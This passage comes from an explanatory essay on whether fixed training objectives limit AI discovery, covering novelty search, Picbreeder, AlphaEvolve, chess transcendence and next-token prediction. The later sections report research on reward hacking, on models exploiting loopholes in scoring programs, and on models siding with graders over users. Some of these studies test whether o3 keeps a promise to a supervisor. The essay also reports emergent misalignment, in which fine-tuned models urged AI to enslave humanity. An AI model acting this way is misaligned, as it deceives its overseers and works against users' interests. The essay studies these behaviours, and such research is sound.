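| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
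| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding nearness to the goal worked no better than assigning scores at random. Even in the medium maze, it took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. Novelty search also did better at evolving a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Rewarding distance produced walkers that covered 2.9 metres on average and often fell after a few steps. Novelty search produced walkers that averaged 4.0 metres, and the best covered 13.7 metres.

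A reward based on distance along the corridors, rather than straight-line distance, would have had no dead ends, but the experimenter would need to know the route already to compute it. In a real search for something new, nobody knows the route in advance.

Novelty search also depends on human choices. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved the hard maze in 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding nearness to the exit solved it in 2. A robot outside the maze can always stop somewhere new without learning anything about corridors. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, which treats equally distant places on opposite sides of the exit as the same, the success rate also fell, to 11 of 40 runs. Budd and Scarfe (2026) make a similar point about creativity in general in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*.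 They accept that discovery involves luck, but think that lucky accidents happen to people whose understanding of a subject already restricts where they look.

Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective. They suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it.

### Picbreeder

Much of the case against objectives comes from a website called Picbreeder, which Stanley and his students opened in 2007. It showed the user 15 abstract images. The user picked the most appealing, and the program produced 15 variations on it. A small network generated each image by computing the brightness of every point from its coordinates. The program made the variations by randomly changing the network. Users could publish an image, and anyone else could continue from it.

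According to Quanta Magazine (2019), Stanley was playing with the site when an alien turned into a race car. He had started from another user's alien face and meant to breed more alien faces. "I was not trying to breed a car," he told the University of Central Florida (UCF, 2015), where he worked. The discovery bothered him because it contradicted what he had learned about how people achieve things.

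Such accidents seem to have been common on the site. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports over 7,500 published images, 88% of which continued from an earlier one. The average image had about 151 generations behind it, spread over roughly ten earlier published images. Most images that users rated highly had parents that they hadn't rated highly, so a site that kept only highly rated images would have lost the ancestors of many later favourites. Ratings were still somewhat useful, since a highly rated image had about four times as many highly rated children as the average image.

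In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) then tried to breed six existing images. They used the same evolutionary software but replaced the human user with a score for resemblance to the target. They gave the program ten times as many images per generation and up to 30,000 generations. Users had reached one target, a skull, in 74 generations, but none of 20 automated runs came close to it. The runs also failed on a butterfly, and only one reached an eye, taking 4,840 generations where users had taken 12. Eleven runs reproduced a simple crescent, but their networks averaged 26 connections, compared with 7 in the original.

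The search failed because it rewarded resemblance to the skull, and the skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley point out that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made the problem worse, because it would have given these ancestors even lower scores.

Stanley and Lehman generalise from such cases in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, arguing that ambitious objectives tend to lead to dead ends, and that evolution, technology, mathematics and art have all been productive without a single fixed goal. Budd and Scarfe add the example of YouTube, which began as a video dating site. On this view, a person or program trying to discover something great should collect whatever is interesting, because any of it might be a step towards something nobody has imagined.

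The Picbreeder evidence is weaker than it looks. Woolley and Stanley picked their targets after users had found them. A community that publishes thousands of images will find some that look like familiar objects, but that doesn't mean it would find a skull a second time. Woolley and Stanley concede that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They argue that the site should be judged by its steady supply of interesting images, not by any one of them. That standard is reasonable for art, but a laboratory that wants a treatment for a particular disease can't be satisfied with an interesting result about something else.

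The search method was also partly responsible for the failure. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which gradient descent easily reproduced Picbreeder images. Gradient descent, the method that trains language models, calculates how to change every connection to reduce the error, whereas evolution tries random changes. But this worked only because the experimenters had the finished image to compare with, and someone looking for an unknown proof has no finished proof to use in the same way.

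### New to an observer, and learnable

Stanley's advice to collect what is interesting leaves open what "interesting" means. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, replace it with a definition that refers to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ products. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later product $T'$ that is harder to predict:

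$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more products always makes any given later one easier to predict, so that for all $t < t' < T$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. They are novel if they become harder and harder to predict for an observer who has stopped watching, and learnable if seeing more of the earlier outputs makes later ones easier to predict. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a system that designs aircraft can be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse couldn't learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them.

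Random noise fails the test. Suppose a machine prints the results of fair coin flips. An observer soon learns that heads and tails are equally likely, and from then on the average error stays at 0.69 per flip, so there is no more novelty. If the machine instead occasionally switches at random to an unrelated kind of noise, it keeps surprising the observer, but the earlier noise doesn't help predict the next kind, so the output isn't learnable.

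Go passes the test for open-endedness, even though its rules and reward never change. Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of AlphaGo as the system's products. Later versions played in ways that experts found improbable, and people who studied the games got better at playing against the program. This is evidence against the view that a fixed objective must stop discovery, because self-play kept changing what counted as a good move.

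Hughes and colleagues add that this kind of open-endedness is narrow and can run out. They discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Go would also stop producing new strategies eventually, because the game is finite and a program that played it perfectly could not improve.

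"Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" concludes that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text can't be open-ended for an observer who is able to learn the same collection. It allows two exceptions. Developers can retrain the model on new data, and text in the prompt can lead the model to combine ideas in new ways, provided that something outside the model checks the results.

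### Why both sides claim evolution

Evolution roughly fits the definition. An observer who knew only single-celled life would have found fish hard to predict and bats even harder, but knowing about the bones in a fish's fins makes a bat's wing less surprising. Evolution would not satisfy the strict formula, which requires every extra observation to improve every later prediction. For example, a longer record of dinosaurs would have made it harder to foresee the rise of mammals after the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

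People who think simple objectives are enough can point out that natural selection applies one simple test, whether an organism reproduces, and this test produced eyes, wings and human brains. People who distrust objectives reply that none of these was a target. Woolley and Stanley write that "Nature has no final objective", and an early worm's survival did not depend on how much it resembled a human.

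Both descriptions are accurate. Reproduction is a fixed test, but what it takes to pass depends on climate, predators, parasites and rivals, which all change, partly through evolution itself. The test also sets only a minimum, and organisms that meet it can differ in many ways, so variations with no immediate use can survive and later become steps to something else. Lehman and Stanley describe evolution as partly a passive search for novelty among organisms that meet this minimum. They cite biologists who doubt that selection explains the growth of complexity, a view they call controversial, and acknowledge that there is no evidence that evolution explicitly searches for novelty.

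Simulations suggest that the simple test is not enough. In Tierra, a virtual world from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for a computer's resources. Parasites appeared, followed by programs immune to them. But Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and similar worlds eventually stopped producing much that was new. Many researchers concluded that the worlds were too simple. If so, evolution on Earth supports the claim that a simple objective can produce a great deal in a rich enough world. But it took billions of years and enormous populations, and nobody knows how much of either was necessary.

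### Novelty is a number too

Novelty search still maximises a single number, so its successes don't show that a single number is the wrong kind of thing to maximise.

The same is true of curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning. The simplest kind pays an agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly, which encourages it to explore. But a television showing static can trap such an agent, because static is always hard to predict and so always pays. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose work on artificial curiosity began in 1990 according to Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, proposed a reward for compression progress that avoids the trap. It pays the agent for finding a shorter description of what it has already observed:

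$$r = L_{\text{before}}(h) - L_{\text{after}}(h),$$

where $h$ is the history of observations and $L$ is the number of bits that the agent needs to describe it before and after learning. Suppose the agent has seen 1,000 random binary digits. It needs about 1,000 bits to describe them however long it studies them, so it earns nothing. If the digits instead repeat a ten-digit pattern, and noticing this cuts the description to 30 bits, the agent earns 970. It earns nothing for noticing the pattern again. Static and familiar facts are both worthless under this reward, much as Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes both.

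Under all of these rewards, a behaviour earns less when it is repeated. The dispute is therefore about whether a result's value should stay fixed or change with what the system has already found. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the formula for novelty stays the same and only its inputs change, which are the archive or the agent's knowledge.

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) let the reward formula change as well, with creatures in a simulated ecosystem revising their own reward functions as they learned. The population gave up a behaviour that had earned reward at first but turned out to harm the population. This may help when the designer's first reward is wrong, but it also means the designer no longer decides what the creatures pursue.

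### Keeping a score and a varied archive

Searching only for novelty is wasteful when most new things are worthless, and pursuing only a higher score leads to dead ends. Quality-diversity search combines the two goals by looking for many different kinds of solutions and trying to find the best of each kind. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015.

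MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into a grid. For walking robots, the grid's axes might be stride length and body height, and the score might be speed. The program picks a robot from a random cell, changes it slightly, tests the new robot, and finds its cell. If that cell is empty, the program stores the new robot there, and if it is occupied, the program keeps the faster of the two. A slow robot with an unusual stride therefore survives as long as no faster robot falls in the same cell, and one of its descendants may become the fastest robot of all in a different cell.

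Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) used this method to give a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 ways to walk. After they damaged one of its legs, the robot tried promising gaits from the map and, in under two minutes, found one that worked. POET, a later system that Hughes and colleagues describe, evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that must cross them, and regularly moves agents between courses. Some agents learned to cross courses that could not be solved by direct training, because those agents had first learned something useful on other courses.

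FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, apply the idea to computer programs, using a language model instead of random changes to produce new programs. FunSearch (Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simple program that solves a problem badly. It prompts the model with some of the better programs so far to write an improved one, then runs and scores the result automatically. It keeps several separate populations so that a single early success can't take over, and periodically replaces the weakest populations with copies of programs from the stronger ones.

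FunSearch's main result concerned cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three in a line. The card game Set is a four-dimensional version of the problem, in which players can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without any three forming a valid set. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch wrote a program that built one with 512. Hughes and colleagues noted at the time that such systems had so far worked only in specific domains.

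AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, partly achieved that. It edits whole programs instead of a single function and stores them in an archive partly modelled on MAP-Elites. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. On a collection of over 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also improved scheduling in Google's data centres, recovering 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

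Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and improved several known results. They also found that it was good at exploiting loopholes in the programs that scored its answers. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, released an open version of AlphaEvolve called ShinkaEvolve, which rejects new programs that are too similar to those it already has. It set a record for packing circles into a square after testing only about 150 programs.

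These results count against the strong claim that objectives prevent discovery, because every score was fixed in advance. They fit the weaker claim that a search should keep more than its current best candidate. How much the variety contributed is harder to say. Results got worse when DeepMind's researchers removed AlphaEvolve's evolutionary loop, but that also stopped the system from building on any earlier program, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of variety. In both systems, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring program.

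### Picbreeder without people

Earle and colleagues, from Sakana AI, MIT and New York University, tested whether AI can also do without a stated goal. They rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which take in images and text. Most of the experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model looked at 100 images from a shared archive and chose one to continue from, or started from scratch. It then selected parents from a set of 15 images in each of 20 generations, published one image and titled it. Other copies of the model rated the published images from 1 to 5. Nobody told the models what to make. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated it six times.

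They measured the archives in four ways. Semantic recall is how closely the images match a list of 1,824 everyday things. Visual coverage is how widely the images spread out when a computer places similar ones close together. Semantic coverage is the same measure applied to short captions that a model wrote for the images. Tree balance is how evenly the family tree branches, and it is low when agents keep returning to a few favourites.

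They also varied the agents' personalities. Another model wrote up to 1,000 descriptions of character traits, and each session began with one of them. One agent, for example, was searching for "the dry red color of terracotta clay".

| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, no personalities | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
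| Agents, 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Agents, 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Agents, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

Without personalities, the agents produced archives that were hardly more varied than those produced by random choices, with dozens of near-copies of foxes and fishbones. Ten personalities didn't help, apparently because each agent kept to its own part of the archive. The terracotta agent, for example, filled its part with almost identical patches of red. With 1,000 personalities, an agent seldom found its own earlier work among the 100 images it could choose from, and probably had to start from an image that didn't suit it. Earle and colleagues think this mismatch may have led the agents to make bolder choices.

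With 1,000 personalities, the agents nearly match people on these numbers and exceed them in semantic coverage. But 10 to 20% of the images in those archives were noisy grey patterns that meant nothing to a human viewer. The captioning model described them in many different ways, which probably inflated the score. Semantic recall is also too coarse to be strong evidence, since it puts the agents level with people even though the researchers found the human archive clearly more evocative and varied.

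Other changes helped less. Replacing a quarter of the agents' selections with random ones increased variety but made the images less sharp. Letting agents see their last ten steps instead of only the last one made the archives less varied, and several runs filled up with soda cans. The project's web page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), shows the top-rated images from one such run, all of them can lids with the maximum rating of 5. Without a stated goal, the agents still chose images according to the model's own preferences, which can also act as a fixed objective.

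Two family trees that both reached a car show how people and agents still differ. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The agents' line went from a chrome bird to a driver's seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car, and afterwards stayed with chrome cars. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), Sakana AI's announcement of the work, concludes that people are better at recognising a lucky accident, developing it and then making a larger leap, and that nobody yet fully understands why. The gap may depend on the model, but the newer model wasn't always better. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and tended to keep perfecting the same idea.

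The web page also compares the networks behind three skulls. In the network that people bred, changing a single connection can open the mouth or wink an eye. In the one that gradient descent produced from a target image, similar changes break up the skull's shape. The agents' skull falls in between, because it changes smoothly and still looks like a skull, but no single connection controls a recognisable feature. Three skulls are too few to establish a rule, but they support Woolley and Stanley's suspicion that how a result is reached affects how easily someone can build on it.

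## Does a narrow training objective make a narrow system?

The models that replaced Picbreeder's users had learned most of their taste by predicting what people write. People often argue that this training also limits how good a model can become, because a system that learns by imitating people can at best match them.

### The ceiling argument

A perfect predictor reproduces the frequencies of human text, so its answers should be only as original as those of the people it learned from. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who write up an attempt at a mathematical problem, 3 find an elegant proof, 400 find a routine one and the rest make a mistake. The predictor will produce the elegant proof about 3 times in 1,000.

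Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this into a theorem. They assume that the training data come from $k$ experts, each equally likely to answer any given question, and that the learner has unlimited data. The predictor with the lowest loss is then the average of the experts,

$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x),$$

where $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Its expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the predictor scores 60, and no average can exceed the best expert.

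The assumption that experts answer randomly chosen questions matters because people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a chemist gets 90% of chemistry questions right and 20% of history questions, and a historian has the opposite record. On an even mix of the two subjects, each scores 55%. If both answer randomly chosen questions, the predictor also scores 55%. But if the chemist writes only about chemistry and the historian only about history, the predictor learns to answer 90% of questions correctly in both subjects, and so scores higher than either expert. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor might do this without the assumption, but leave the analysis to later work.

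The model's success rate also depends on the prompt. If 1% of authors solve hard problems half the time and everyone else solves them 1% of the time, the overall rate is about 1.5%. A prompt that makes it clear that one of the strong authors is writing raises the rate to 50%, which matches those authors but doesn't exceed them. A prompt can also be unlike anything in the training data, such as a list of 200 experimental results that no person has ever read together. The model then has no human frequency to match, and its performance depends on how the network generalises, which the ceiling argument doesn't predict.

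### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) makes a different objection to the argument. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out that predicting a text may take more skill than writing it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "10403, 101, 103" only had to multiply, but a model that has read "10403" has to find the factors to predict the rest. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, the writer still needs only one multiplication, while common encryption schemes rely on the factors being too hard to find.

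Less contrived text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, so predicting it well would require knowing the science better than the researchers did beforehand. A news story depends on events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Authors may also spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict in a fixed number of computational steps per token. Yudkowsky credits the general idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who described text as the shadow of the processes that caused it. In his view, learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes.

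Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' task is harder than being a human. Several commenters on the essay accepted its conclusion but rejected this step. A human brain also faces tasks that nobody performs perfectly, such as predicting what the eyes will see next, so the same reasoning would make being a human harder than being a human. The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token prediction to the brain's prediction of the next piece of sense data, and argues that "next-token predictor" describes people as well as it describes AI.

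Despite this criticism, the objective still rewards improvement beyond the human level, because the loss keeps falling as a model's skill rises. But training may not achieve that improvement. If lists of prime products make up a billionth of the training text, even perfect factoring would hardly change the loss, and small updates may never lead to a method of factoring. Models trained on next-token prediction also have trouble learning some much simpler tasks that require planning.

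Even a model that had learned such skills might not display them. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows a person so well that she can guess which mistakes that person will make. When she plays the part, she makes those mistakes, although she could have avoided them. Similarly, a model could predict text better than any human and still write ordinary human text when sampled. In that case, the ceiling argument would apply to the text the model writes but not to what the network is able to do, and the practical problem would be getting the model to use its skills.

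### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues found that one way to do this is to lower the temperature. They trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, on games from the chess website Lichess. The models saw only the written moves and the results, not the rules or the board. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

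At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500. The weakest model's training data therefore contained no player within about 500 rating points of its own level, a gap at which the stronger player normally scores well over 90%. At a temperature of 1, none of the models surpassed the players it was trained on, as the theorem predicts.

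The gain comes from a kind of majority vote. Picture a position in which three players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make a mistake. If each has a different favourite mistake, the average gives the best move 40% and each mistake 20%. The best move is now the most likely one, even though every player gets it wrong more often than right. If all three favour the same mistake, the average gives the best move 40% and the mistake 60%. The chance that the model plays the best move then depends on the temperature as follows:

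| Players' mistakes | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| The same | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature removes errors that differ from player to player and entrenches errors that players share.

In the real games, most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the fact that weak players often lose through a single blunder in an otherwise reasonable game. The lowest temperature also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%.

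The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 involves more than random mistakes. Stronger players would then share their remaining weaknesses, which a vote can't remove. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the higher-rated group did play less varied moves. But with only three groups, this explanation is plausible but not well tested.

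A majority vote helps remove errors, but it can also suppress original ideas, because it favours moves that many players find some of the time over those that hardly anybody finds. In the earlier example of the mathematical problem, a low temperature would almost eliminate the elegant proof. Zhang and colleagues say that their result concerns the removal of errors and is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

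In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described two more ways a model can surpass its teachers, besides the majority vote, which they call skill denoising. Skill selection means relying on whichever expert knows the subject, as with the chemist and the historian. Skill generalisation means combining what different experts know to answer a question none of them could answer alone. To study all three, they built an artificial world of linked facts and simulated experts who each knew part of it, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped models surpass the experts. Skill generalisation is the closest of the three to invention, since it corresponds to Boden's combinational creativity, but what a model can produce this way still depends on which facts the experts supplied.

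### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Chess models have a narrow objective and a narrow subject. A large language model has already learned about a wide range of subjects, and training it further on one small task can change how it behaves on other tasks.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise at odds with human interests, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such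 answers.

A control experiment helps to explain why. Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples produced almost no malicious answers, so the flawed code alone can't account for the effect. The effect seems to depend on the kind of assistant that would supply the code, which is a harmful one in the original experiment and a helpful one in the control.

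The leading explanation builds on this. To predict text by millions of people, a network has to represent what kind of person is writing. Training may most easily get it to produce sabotaged code by shifting it towards a malicious character, which also affects its answers to other questions. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters and that grew stronger in models with emergent misalignment. Strengthening this pattern in a normal model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved the answers. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was also enough to bring a misaligned model back to normal.

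The effect is uneven but partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a network's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The training also shifted the network's activity on test questions in much the same directions as on the training examples. The researchers tried other training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

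Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations in health, science, education and other fields. According to OpenAI, the models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including in areas the training did not cover, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undermine them.

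These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that narrow training must have narrow effects. They are weaker evidence about invention, because a disposition spread rather than an ability. The breadth also came from the earlier training on text. A network trained from scratch on only 6,000 flawed programs couldn't give any answer to a question about ruling the world.

### What training rewards and what a model pursues

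In all these cases the developer chose the examples or the reward, but the model learned something the developer had not specified. In a well-known example from reinforcement learning, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters moved it, the agent still ran to the right and avoided obstacles, often ignoring the coin. Its skills carried over to the new levels, but its goal, as far as it had one, had never been to collect the coin.

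In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against the assumption that an agent trained on reward must come to want reward. In the training methods he discusses, a program uses the reward to adjust the agent's parameters, which makes whatever computation led to a high reward more likely. The reward never enters the agent's deliberations. The agent could end up caring about reward, about the task, or about something that happened to accompany both.

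Turner proposes a test for whether an agent is a reward optimiser. Suppose an agent has earned its rewards by eating pizza. It is a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. An agent that had only learned to like pizza would fail the test, even though it had collected just as much reward during training.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions and are the usual methods for RLHF and RLVR. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, had objected that reward is the target for many other algorithms. AlphaZero is an example, since its search through possible moves directly optimizes for winning, which is what its reward measures. So the gap between the reward and the learned goal depends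 on the training method, and it is widest in the methods used for language models.

Silver and colleagues claim that maximising reward is enough for intelligence. This can be true even if the model never thinks about reward, as long as training keeps reinforcing behaviour that requires skill. But even with an excellent reward for originality, a developer can't assume that the trained model will value originality.

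### Models that side with the grader

It is hard to observe whether models come to pursue reward, because a model trying to help the user and a model trying to get a good grade behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers are from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They define reward-seeking as basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader may be a reward model, a test or a monitor.

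In one of their examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers "4". Such cases are suggestive, but a model may discount information in a prompt, and its written reasoning doesn't always match what it does. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further.

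They wrote large numbers of artificial papers, news articles and textbooks and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a repeated operation in the programming language Python, while users want ordinary loops. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured

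$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the code has feature $f$, $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is that of the other authority. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the user would have a negative gap. The comparison also removes any effect of merely reading a lot about comprehensions, because both copies did.

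Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained for capabilities, with no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the gaps stayed small throughout. The training had thus made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

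The same pattern appeared in a test with higher stakes. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or task completion. The early version's behaviour depended much less on this belief.

To check the method, the researchers tried it on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks. The cheating model's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's impression that the cheating was less ingrained in that model. The method also correctly identified which authority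 each of three other models had learned to flatter.

The measurement looks sound, but the trend comes from a single training run and may not hold in other models. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* failing to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. This is evidence against the view that any RLVR turns a model into a reward-seeker, but it doesn't show that the original finding was wrong, because the two models differ in many ways, including the amount and variety of their reinforcement learning.

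### Which habits spread

Variety in the training environments is a plausible reason for the difference. A model can earn reward in an environment with a trick that works only there or with a strategy that works in many environments. Suppose that in each environment the model starts out using a local trick 100 times as often as a general strategy, that both always succeed, and that each round of training multiplies the weight of a successful approach by 1.1. After 100 rounds in one environment, both have grown equally, so the trick is still 100 times as common. If the same 100 rounds are split evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, then each trick gets 10 rounds and grows 2.6-fold. The general strategy gets all 100 and grows almost 14,000-fold, which makes it about 53 times as common as any one of the tricks.

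Working out what the grader wants is a strategy of this kind. The essay *Physics of RL* used a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate. In that model, even a strategy that is very rare at first can come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a testable framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, which people had mostly argued about in words. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments,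 such as seeking reward.

Checking one's work and breaking a problem into parts also work across environments, so the same pressure should favour them. Optimists rely on this mechanism when they expect wide training on checkable problems to produce general skill. If it works as they hope, it may also spread an interest in the grader, because it favours any habit that works across environments, whether or not the habit is welcome. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training could favour, because others would produce the same behaviour while the model is being scored.

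A simple objective can therefore produce abilities and habits that reach far beyond the training tasks without determining how a model will use them. A model trained on thousands of kinds of checkable problems might bring real skill to an unanswered question. It might use that skill to answer the question, or to produce whatever it expects a grader to accept.

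## Does learning one token at a time weaken planned invention?

Some inventions need a plan before the first word. A crime writer usually decides who the murderer is before planting a clue, and a riddle writer normally starts from the answer. A language model has to write the clue before the murderer's name and the question before the answer. Critics of next-token prediction suspect that this makes models bad at planning.

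### Writing in order and learning in order

People often confuse two claims about how next-token prediction could weaken planned invention. The first is that the trouble comes from writing left to right, because a model can't take back a token and its errors pile up. With a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. The second is that the trouble comes from teacher-forcing, the practice of always showing a model the correct earlier tokens when it learns to predict the next one, even when those tokens are part of the answer it is supposed to work out.

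Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, consider a failure to learn more serious than occasional mistakes in a model's output. A model that makes such mistakes may still have learned a good plan, and a program that checks its output and has it try again can correct them. Such a program can't help if the model never learned which token should come next. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small puzzle to show that teacher-forcing can cause this failure to learn.

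### A puzzle that is easy backwards

The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead from one central point. The prompt lists the graph's links in random order, then names the centre and the end of one path. The model must write out the path between them. For example, the centre might be 7 and the paths 7–3–9–4, 7–12–5–8 and 7–2–6–1. If the prompt names 8 as the end, the answer is 7, 12, 5, 8.

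Working backwards makes this easy, because only one link leads to each point. The model can go from 8 to 5, from 5 to 12 and from 12 to 7, then reverse the list. If it works forwards, only the first step is hard to choose, because three links leave the centre.

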